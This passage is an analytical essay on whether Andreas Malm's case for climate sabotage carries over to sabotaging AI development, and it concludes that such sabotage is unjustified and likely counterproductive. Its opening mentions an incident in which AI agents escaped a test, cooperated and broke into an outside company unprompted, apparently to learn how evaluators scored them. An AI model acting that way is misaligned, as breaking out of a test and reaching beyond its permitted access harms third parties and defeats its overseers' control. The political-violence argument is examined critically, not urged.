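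The executives' warnings are better evidence that they are culpable than that extinction is likely. A person who thinks a project might kill everyone and carries on with it is more culpable than one who never considered the possibility, but both could be wrong about the odds. The break-in is better evidence about the odds, because it shows that agents can get out of a test, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside company without being asked to. It does not show that they would try to kill people, or that they could. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluators scored the test. To cause extinction, agents would need far greater abilities, goals that set them against human survival, and enough time before anyone stopped them. The incident should probably raise most people's estimates of the risk, and it gives governments a strong reason to intervene, but it falls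 well short of the near-certainty that would justify private individuals in using force.

### Who is harmed, and by what

Malm's argument already covers diffuse harms. The victims of climate change are spread across the world, and nobody can trace a death in a flood to one pipeline. So the argument could still apply to AI even though nobody can point to the victims of a particular data center.

McLaughlin and Jubb (2026), in *Not just war*, think this defeats the appeal to defence even for the climate. On the dominant view in contemporary just war theory, they argue, violence can be justified only by individuals' defensive rights, and it is hard to show that anyone has caused enough climate harm to be liable to defensive force. Violent protest is also unlikely to be necessary to protect anyone, because it would leave each person about as vulnerable as before. If they are right, Malm needs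 a justification that treats climate change as a collective threat, and someone sabotaging AI would need one that treats AI the same way.

The main difference is that burning fuel always emits carbon dioxide, whereas much of AI's harm depends on how it is used. A litre of petrol releases the same amount in an ambulance as in a sports car, so disabling either engine prevents some emissions. But one data center may handle a hospital's records, a shop's accounts and the training of a new AI model. Deepfakes come from what people ask a model to produce, and job losses from what employers do with it. The risk of extinction, if there is one, comes mainly from the most capable models. Every computation uses electricity, but attacking a data center for that reason would be climate sabotage.

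A defender of AI sabotage could point out that pipelines have mixed uses too, since oil heats homes and fuels ambulances. Malm deals with this by choosing his targets. He told Monbiot that sabotage should hit things whose loss would not make "people at the bottom of the pile" cry, and a superyacht is easy to tell from a rice paddy. There may be an AI equivalent of the yacht, hardware that only trains frontier models, but outsiders can't see what a computer is working on, companies can switch chips between training and serving customers, and a model in training this month may be helping doctors the next.

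This makes step 4 harder to defend. Malm treats his exception for property that people need to live as a rare case, and he has some evidence that attacks on oil can spare people. He cites two Norwegian defence researchers who in 2004 found 262 attacks on oil installations and staff among 5,000 recorded acts of terrorism. Only 11 per cent of those attacks caused any casualties. That count probably covers people hurt at the scene, and would miss a patient who died because a hospital had lost its computers. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns of such deaths, and the Berlin power cut affected far more than its target. Where AI shares computing with services such as hospitals, Malm's exception could easily become the normal case.

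Robeyns's *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022) is a post about Malm's book on the academic blog Crooked Timber. In the comments, Chris Armstrong, who had reviewed the book, suggested a better test, which is whether an action is harmful rather than whether it is violent. He noted that smashing something up can be fairly harmless, while a peaceful blockade can stop people getting to hospital. This test helps Malm defend deflating SUV tyres, but it makes AI sabotage harder to defend, because the people most likely to suffer are ones the saboteur doesn't know about. The economist John Quiggin objected more simply that destroying property always carries some risk of killing or injuring someone, which applies to both causes.

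### Last resort

*The Morality of Ecosabotage* (Young, 2001) leaves open how long people must try lawful methods before they can say those methods have failed, but it borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Campaigners had spent more than a century trying to strengthen Britain's 1876 law on animal experiments. Malm can point to what he calls "three decades of institutionalised logorrhoea" about the climate, after which emissions were still rising.

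Manson finds it plausible that Reznicek and Montoya, the pipeline saboteurs, acted as a last resort. They had already tried public hearings, petitions, hunger strikes, boycotts and encampments. But Manson says less destructive actions are always preferable, and calls the case for what they did "not straightforward". Reznicek received an eight-year prison sentence and Montoya six years.

Other philosophers are less sure that the climate movement has run out of options. Robeyns recommends Malm's book, but says nobody knows whether a much larger combination of lawsuits, mass protests, green parties and divestment would achieve the same results. She cites Urgenda, a group whose lawsuit pressed the Dutch government to meet its own climate targets. David Benatar told Daily Maverick, in *The ethics of eco-sabotage*, that there is a very strong presumption against illegal means in a democracy. In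 the same article, Darrel Moellendorf accepted that the fossil fuel industry distorts democratic politics, but thought sabotage had to help build a mass movement against the industry. He said sabotage that only delayed a pipeline would be "merely symbolic violence".

The campaign against advanced AI is much younger. It had little public presence before the open letter of March 2023, but by December 2026 its lawful political efforts were moving quickly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few races, but that pro-safety campaign groups had done well, the industry's groups had done poorly, and strong legislation had become much more likely. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three major proposals that Congress already had to consider. Each would create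 a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

Several states have gone further and passed laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times.

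None of this has stopped an AI company from training a model. President Trump would have to sign any bill, and Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The state laws mostly require companies to disclose and report information. Political activity is also no proof of success, and Malm could point out that emissions kept rising in the 1990s while governments signed climate treaties. But nobody can yet say that lawful means have failed when the lawsuits are a few weeks old and the new Congress doesn't take office until January. The public may agree, since Manson cites research suggesting that people judge environmental sabotage more harshly when green parties are gaining ground.

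The obvious reply is that AI leaves no decades to wait. Malm gives much the same answer to the objection that activists had not yet given nonviolence a fair chance, which he calls the "objection from time". William Smith, whose tests for direct action Malm borrows, also thinks urgency can override the presumption in favour of lawful protest when too much damage would occur before the public had time to reconsider.

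Whether the reply works depends partly on the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's predictions, made in April and May, of when AI will outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert predicted 2050, and the median forecaster with an excellent record predicted 2047. AI has advanced quickly since then, and both dates may be far too late. But if they are roughly right, there are about two decades left to act through politics.

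Suppose instead that there are three years. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would take 18 months to start, so they could still arrive in time if Congress passed the bill soon. Even if politics proved too slow, sabotage would be no more effective, because a saboteur would have the same three years to change investors' minds.

One reader of Robeyns's post argued that the climate movement differs from all earlier ones because it faces a deadline. Another replied that campaigners against nuclear catastrophe, "unfriendly AI" and even a new building development all face deadlines, which are "part of the ordinary stuff of politics" and no reason to step outside it. That reply goes a little too far, since a real emergency does change what people may do. But almost any campaign can announce a deadline, and Smith also requires a serious and irreversible harm.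 Whether AI meets that requirement depends on the disputed probability of such harm.

### The abortion clinic

The Spectator Australia's *The green movement flirts with violent sabotage* (2021) objected that Malm's reasoning would also serve causes he presumably detests. It rewrote a radio interview with him so that the guest was the author of *How to Blow Up an Abortion Clinic*. It called both movements "internally consistent" and said the only real difference was that one had official approval. It also wrongly called the militant anti-abortion movement "largely hypothetical". American militants have bombed and burned clinics since the 1970s, and have murdered doctors.

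Fox News reported a later exchange in which an interviewer raised a similar objection, telling Malm that people could not support political violence for causes they cared about and oppose it for others. Malm answered, "Of course we can. Why not?", and the interviewer accused him of "moral hypocrisy". The charge fails if the causes differ in a relevant way, but Malm has to identify the difference.

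Young had worked through the problem twenty years earlier. Someone who thinks it permissible to wreck a bulldozer for a cause they value must either allow others to bomb clinics for theirs or find a relevant difference. If they allow everyone to use sabotage, and everyone with a cause does so once legal channels fail, society falls into disorder. Young considers two possible differences. The first is that the environmental saboteur's beliefs and values are rational and the bomber's are not, which Young concedes amounts to "we're right, you're wrong". The second is that environmental sabotage does more good than harm and other kinds usually don't. This can't exclude clinic bombings on principle, because one that did more good than harm by the bomber's values would pass.

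Some of Malm's other premises better distinguish climate sabotage from attacks on abortion clinics. Climate activists can cite the Paris Agreement as the broken charter that Smith would ideally require, while a clinic operating within the law has usually broken no such promise. But Smith would waive this condition if the harm were severe enough. Malm also makes an exception for property people need. Patients depend on a clinic for medical care, so destroying it is more like poisoning a well than sinking a yacht. But someone who believes that abortion is murder won't accept that the patients' needs settle the matter.

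Manson has the strongest answer, although Malm never quite gives it himself. Manson argues that people who bypass democratic politics and force their will on others must appeal to a value that nobody may reject, such as the basic human rights of people alive now. Manson therefore excludes sabotage in defence of an animal's equal right to life, because people reasonably disagree about whether animals have it. The same reasoning would exclude attacks on abortion clinics, since people disagree about the moral status of a fetus. An opponent of abortion will reply that slaveholders also denied that their victims had rights. Manson doesn't think the majority decides who has rights, but the argument still depends heavily on which disagreements count as reasonable.

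Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will cause it. The disagreement over abortion is about morality, since people broadly agree on what happens in an abortion clinic. Manson's requirement of a shared value therefore rules out bombing clinics but not sabotaging AI. Young's first test wouldn't reliably rule out AI sabotage either, since well-informed people can arrive at very different estimates of the risk without being irrational.

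Malm's claims about climate harm rest on evidence that others have good reason to accept, and an AI saboteur has no comparable evidence. It seems fair to demand such evidence from anyone who imposes burdens on people who haven't agreed to them. Future incidents could provide it for AI. Governments would then have the same evidence and far better means of acting on it, but if they still refused to act for years, the case for sabotage would look much more like Malm's.

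Even then, the size of the threat would be a problem. An essay published by Verso, Malm's own publisher, observes that climate change is such an enormous threat that it "can justify any action", which makes the moral case for sabotage easy to make but hard to limit. Farsight's *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage* is inclined to give climate sabotage the benefit of the doubt, but asks whether the same theory can rule out attacks on people.

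Manson gives two reasons for separating sabotage from killing. Killing would be disproportionate, and it would almost never be necessary, because environmental harm nearly always depends on some object that a saboteur could disable instead. The second reason is weaker for AI, since much of what is needed to build a model is knowledge in people's heads. The first would have to hold even for someone who believed that everyone alive was about to die. Manson accepts that if nothing separated attacks on property from attacks on people, sabotage would be impermissible "without exception".

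## Would sabotage slow AI, and what would it do to the movement?

A saboteur with a good moral case would still need the sabotage to work. In step 3, Malm predicts that breaking machines will stop some emissions and frighten investors away from building new machines. In step 5, he predicts that militants will help their moderate allies. Researchers have gathered some evidence on both predictions, but hardly any of it is about AI.

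### How quickly the world replaces lost compute

The usual practical objection to AI sabotage is that the industry can quickly replace whatever is destroyed. AI companies are adding compute, the specialised chips that train and run their models, so fast that the world's supply would soon recover from any loss. A trained model is a file, so its developer can keep copies in several places. Methods spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

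If sabotage slowed one developer, its close rivals would carry on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the best freely downloadable model in October 2026 had the hacking skills that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Saboteurs could not destroy such a model, because thousands of people may already have downloaded it.

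If 1 per cent of the world's AI compute vanished overnight, the total would return to its old level in about four days, by a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The calculation assumes that the computing power of all installed chips grows at the same pace, which is about 8 per cent a month, or 0.25 per cent a day.

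The assumption matters because Epoch AI's October figure covers only new chips, not the whole stock. The assumption looks about right, since Epoch reported in November that total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch also sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. If the stock took twice as long to double, the world would need eight days instead of four.

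The world would still be four days behind where it would have been without the loss, but the lag would shrink, because the number of missing chips stays the same while the total stock grows. After nine months the missing chips would be half a per cent of the total, a lag of about two days. To set the world back by a year, saboteurs would have to destroy about 60 per cent of its AI compute.

Sabotage can delay a single firm much longer than the world average. A company that lost computers it was relying on might fall well behind its competitors. But it could probably rent others, because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, much of the world's AI compute is in use outside the top labs. If the danger is that anybody builds a certain kind of system, delaying one company mostly changes who builds it first.

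Oil is replaceable too. When a pipeline closes, some of the oil travels by rail, and producers elsewhere can pump more. AI differs only in degree. A power station takes years to replace, and the world's stock of power stations grows much more slowly than its AI computing capacity, which doubles every nine months.

### Avoided tonnes and postponed thresholds

Even a slow replacement would leave a deeper problem. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided leaves the planet very slightly cooler than it would otherwise be. Climate saboteurs who cut emissions by 1 per cent would do some good even if they achieved nothing else.

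Extinction from AI wouldn't build up in this way. On the usual account, it becomes possible once somebody builds a system that could overpower humanity, and until then the chips in use do none of that particular harm. Destroying some of them only delays the danger, or passes it to another developer, unless something else stops everyone from building such a system. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with coal depends on this difference.

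The difference isn't clear-cut. A brief stoppage prevents hardly any emissions, because drivers will still burn oil that reaches them a month late. Malm needs the oil to stay in the ground, which requires investors to give up on it. Some of AI's harms also accumulate, including the emissions from the electricity it uses, though reducing those emissions isn't the aim of people who talk about sabotaging AI to prevent extinction.

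Their best reply is that if governments are working towards a treaty or a ban, reaching the threshold later gives them longer to finish. This is reasonable in principle, and it is much of the case for a lawful pause. But the delay has to be long enough to matter, and the sabotage must not make a treaty or ban less likely.

Suppose that a ban is equally likely to arrive on any day in the next three years, and that AI would otherwise cross the threshold at some point in that period. Four extra days would raise the chance that the ban comes first by about 0.4 percentage points (4 days out of 1,095). If public anger at the sabotage lowered that chance by one point, the sabotage would make extinction more likely overall. These numbers are invented, but a delay of a few days helps so little that even a mild backlash would cancel the benefit.

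### Scaring off investors

Malm could answer that he wants a few attacks to persuade investors to put their money elsewhere, and that he never expected to win by destroying equipment faster than companies can replace it. The political theorist Battistoni (2022) points out in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* that Malm spends only a couple of pages on this reasoning and says little about how it would force a government to act.

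She finds it plausible that attacks would make an already unpopular industry look worse to investors. Malm wants states to close down the fossil fuel industry, but she expects the main winners to be green energy companies rather than states. That would disappoint Malm as a Marxist, though it would still help the climate, because money moved from coal to solar power produces energy with far lower emissions. AI has no obvious equivalent to green energy. An investor frightened off one AI company could buy shares in another, or pay for a better guarded data center in a different country.

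The record on fossil fuels gives little support to the idea that sabotage deters investment. Decades of attacks on oil installations, mostly for reasons unrelated to the climate, did not stop most energy investment from going to fossil fuels. The Dakota Access pipeline, which Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya damaged, opened in June 2017 anyway. None of this was the sustained campaign Malm describes, so it doesn't refute him. But he is asking people to risk prison for an untested idea.

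AI investors may be even harder to discourage. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading lab, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies willing to increase spending this much to keep up with their rivals would probably hire guards and treat sabotage as another cost.

Lawful opponents of data centers have had more visible success. Data Center Watch tracks local resistance and sells reports about it. Its *Q2 2025 Update* counted 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were delayed or stopped between late March and June 2025. Its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

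These totals make the opposition look more effective than it is, because they combine cancellations with delays. In an earlier count, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, blocked projects made up only $18 billion of the total. A blocked project can also return. One developer withdrew a $14 billion plan after residents objected, then announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch also warns that power supply, permits and market conditions cause some of the delays. Meanwhile, Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for very large data centers worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described the number as still at historic levels.

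So lawful opposition hasn't visibly slowed the growth of AI either. That hardly matters to someone who simply doesn't want a data center next door. But residents have created some of the investment risk that Malm hoped sabotage would create. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban on data centers. By September 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some state and local governments were imposing restrictions before developers had proposed a project. None of this required sabotage, and an attack would give developers an excuse to treat every objector as a security threat.

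### What militants do to moderates

Step 5 holds only if the radical flank effect is helpful. The experiments closest to Malm's idea are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). The two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, had 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics were either moderate or radical, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

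In the climate version, the radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. People who read about these tactics liked the radicals less than other readers liked a group that held peaceful marches. But they supported the moderate group slightly more, giving it an average score of about 73, compared with 69 from the other readers. The moderates seemed less extreme next to the radicals. Radical aims alone did not have this effect, and reading about radical tactics did not change support for climate policy.

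The result favours Malm, with some reservations. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may make a contrast more likely than in ordinary life. The experiment also can't separate the effect of sabotage from that of the stone throwing, a tactic Malm would reject.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* reports a larger experiment with a different result. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French people a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more support fell for both the activists and climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. People also became less willing to join the movement. The researchers found no sign that a more moderate group benefited. This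 experiment is probably the better test of sabotage, because it had a larger sample and tested damage to infrastructure separately.

The best known evidence from a real protest is about Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the campaign for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long established and much more moderate group. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent of the population. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result, and a survey without a comparison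 group can't exclude other causes. The protesters also blocked traffic, so the survey is weak evidence about the effects of sabotage.

In 2015, Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all with aims as large as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. They found no general benefit from having an armed struggle going on at the same time. Armed struggles were associated with lower public participation in the peaceful campaign, and lower participation was associated with failure. Armed struggle is much more violent than sabotage, so these findings can't settle whether a few saboteurs would help or hurt.

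Other experiments measured how extreme tactics affect support for the cause itself. In Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020), tactics such as vandalism and blocking highways reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint could turn people against the activists without measurably reducing support for climate action. Joly found much the same for mass obstruction. The public clearly dislikes militants. It is less certain that the public also turns against their cause, though the largest experiment suggests that it does when militants damage infrastructure.

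None of this quite tests Malm's favourite example, the fear that Birmingham caused in the Kennedy administration. A government may give way to a movement out of fear even while the public likes the movement less, and an opinion survey would not measure that. But the movement has to be large enough to frighten a government and have a moderate leader ready to negotiate. A few saboteurs without a mass movement would look more like the Earth Liberation Front, whose campaigns Malm himself considers failures.

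None of these experiments was about AI. AI safety groups would find it harder to get the contrast that helped Friends of the Earth, because most people have never heard of these groups and can't easily tell them apart. Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents may deliberately associate moderates with radicals, which could cancel the benefit. Critics of the AI safety movement did this after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

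### Repression and backlash

Malm's critics on the left mostly worry about what would happen after the first attack. Chris Maisano feared that people who start by attacking property won't be able to stop there. Battistoni's example is the Weather Underground, which split from the American student movement against the Vietnam War. It claimed some 25 bombings, including one at the Pentagon, and hurt almost nobody outside the group. But one of its bombs went off by accident in a New York townhouse and killed three of its members. The war went on for another five years, and the left was more divided than before. Malm can point to the low death toll of environmental sabotage, but that doesn't fully answer his critics, because the Weather Underground also chose empty buildings and people still died.

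James Wilt and Ezra Klein raised the danger of repression. Battistoni describes what happened the last time American environmentalists turned to sabotage. After the arson attacks of the 1990s, the FBI named radical environmentalism the main domestic terrorist threat. British undercover officers infiltrated the environmental movement and even fathered children with activists. After the Standing Rock protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, several American states introduced harsh penalties for interfering with oil and gas infrastructure. Those laws also threaten people who have never damaged anything. Battistoni says that merely walking near a pipeline can now lead to a prison term.

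Malm replies that earlier movements suffered far worse, and that the "comfort levels of climate activism in the Global North" are fairly high. Reznicek's eight-year sentence makes this answer seem incomplete. Prosecutors sought longer terms for her and Montoya under rules meant for terrorism. Malm wouldn't call the pair's actions terrorism, but as Battistoni says, the state's definition is the one that counts. She thinks a campaign to force governments to close an industry would almost certainly meet that definition. A campaign to force them to ban AI would have the same aim.

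When police beat protesters who don't fight back, the public may side with the victims, and peaceful campaigners have often relied on this. In *Sabotage is the wrong climate radicalism*, part of a forum on Malm's book in the *Journal of Pacifism and Nonviolence*, Martin (2024) argues that saboteurs lose this advantage because they look like the aggressors. Sabotage also attracts fewer people, since children, old people and people with disabilities can join a strike or a boycott, but most saboteurs have been young and fit. Martin adds that Malm too readily credits militants whenever a campaign used both peaceful and violent methods. Some historians, for example, think the suffragettes won the vote despite the arson.

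Malm has a fair answer to part of this, since he wants sabotage alongside mass protest and would have militants stop if the retaliation became too heavy. But by then the new laws may have passed and the prosecutions begun, and both would continue after the sabotage stopped. George Monbiot's demand that militants be confident of success is strongest here. Malm's reply makes sense for people with little left to lose, but much less sense for a movement whose lawful campaigns are gaining ground.

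AI safety advocates name further drawbacks to sabotage that the climate movement hardly faces. Much AI safety research takes place inside the labs, and some of the people best placed to report a danger work there, whereas oil companies employ few of their own critics. Attacks would make these employees less willing to speak to outsiders, and colleagues might start to see anyone with doubts as a security risk. Reported threats alone led OpenAI to lock down its offices in 2025.

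Companies that feared attack would also say less about where and how they train models, and would let fewer outsiders in. Regulators, evaluators and journalists would then know less about what the companies were building, which would be a bad outcome for people who distrust those companies.

Sabotage would do the most harm to the chances of an international agreement. To enforce limits on advanced AI, countries would need to check each other's compliance, which probably means disclosing where large amounts of compute are and admitting inspectors. Governments would be reluctant to share that information while someone was attacking the sites. They might also suspect a rival state of carrying out an attack, and a country that believes its rivals are sabotaging its AI industry is unlikely to agree to slow that industry down.
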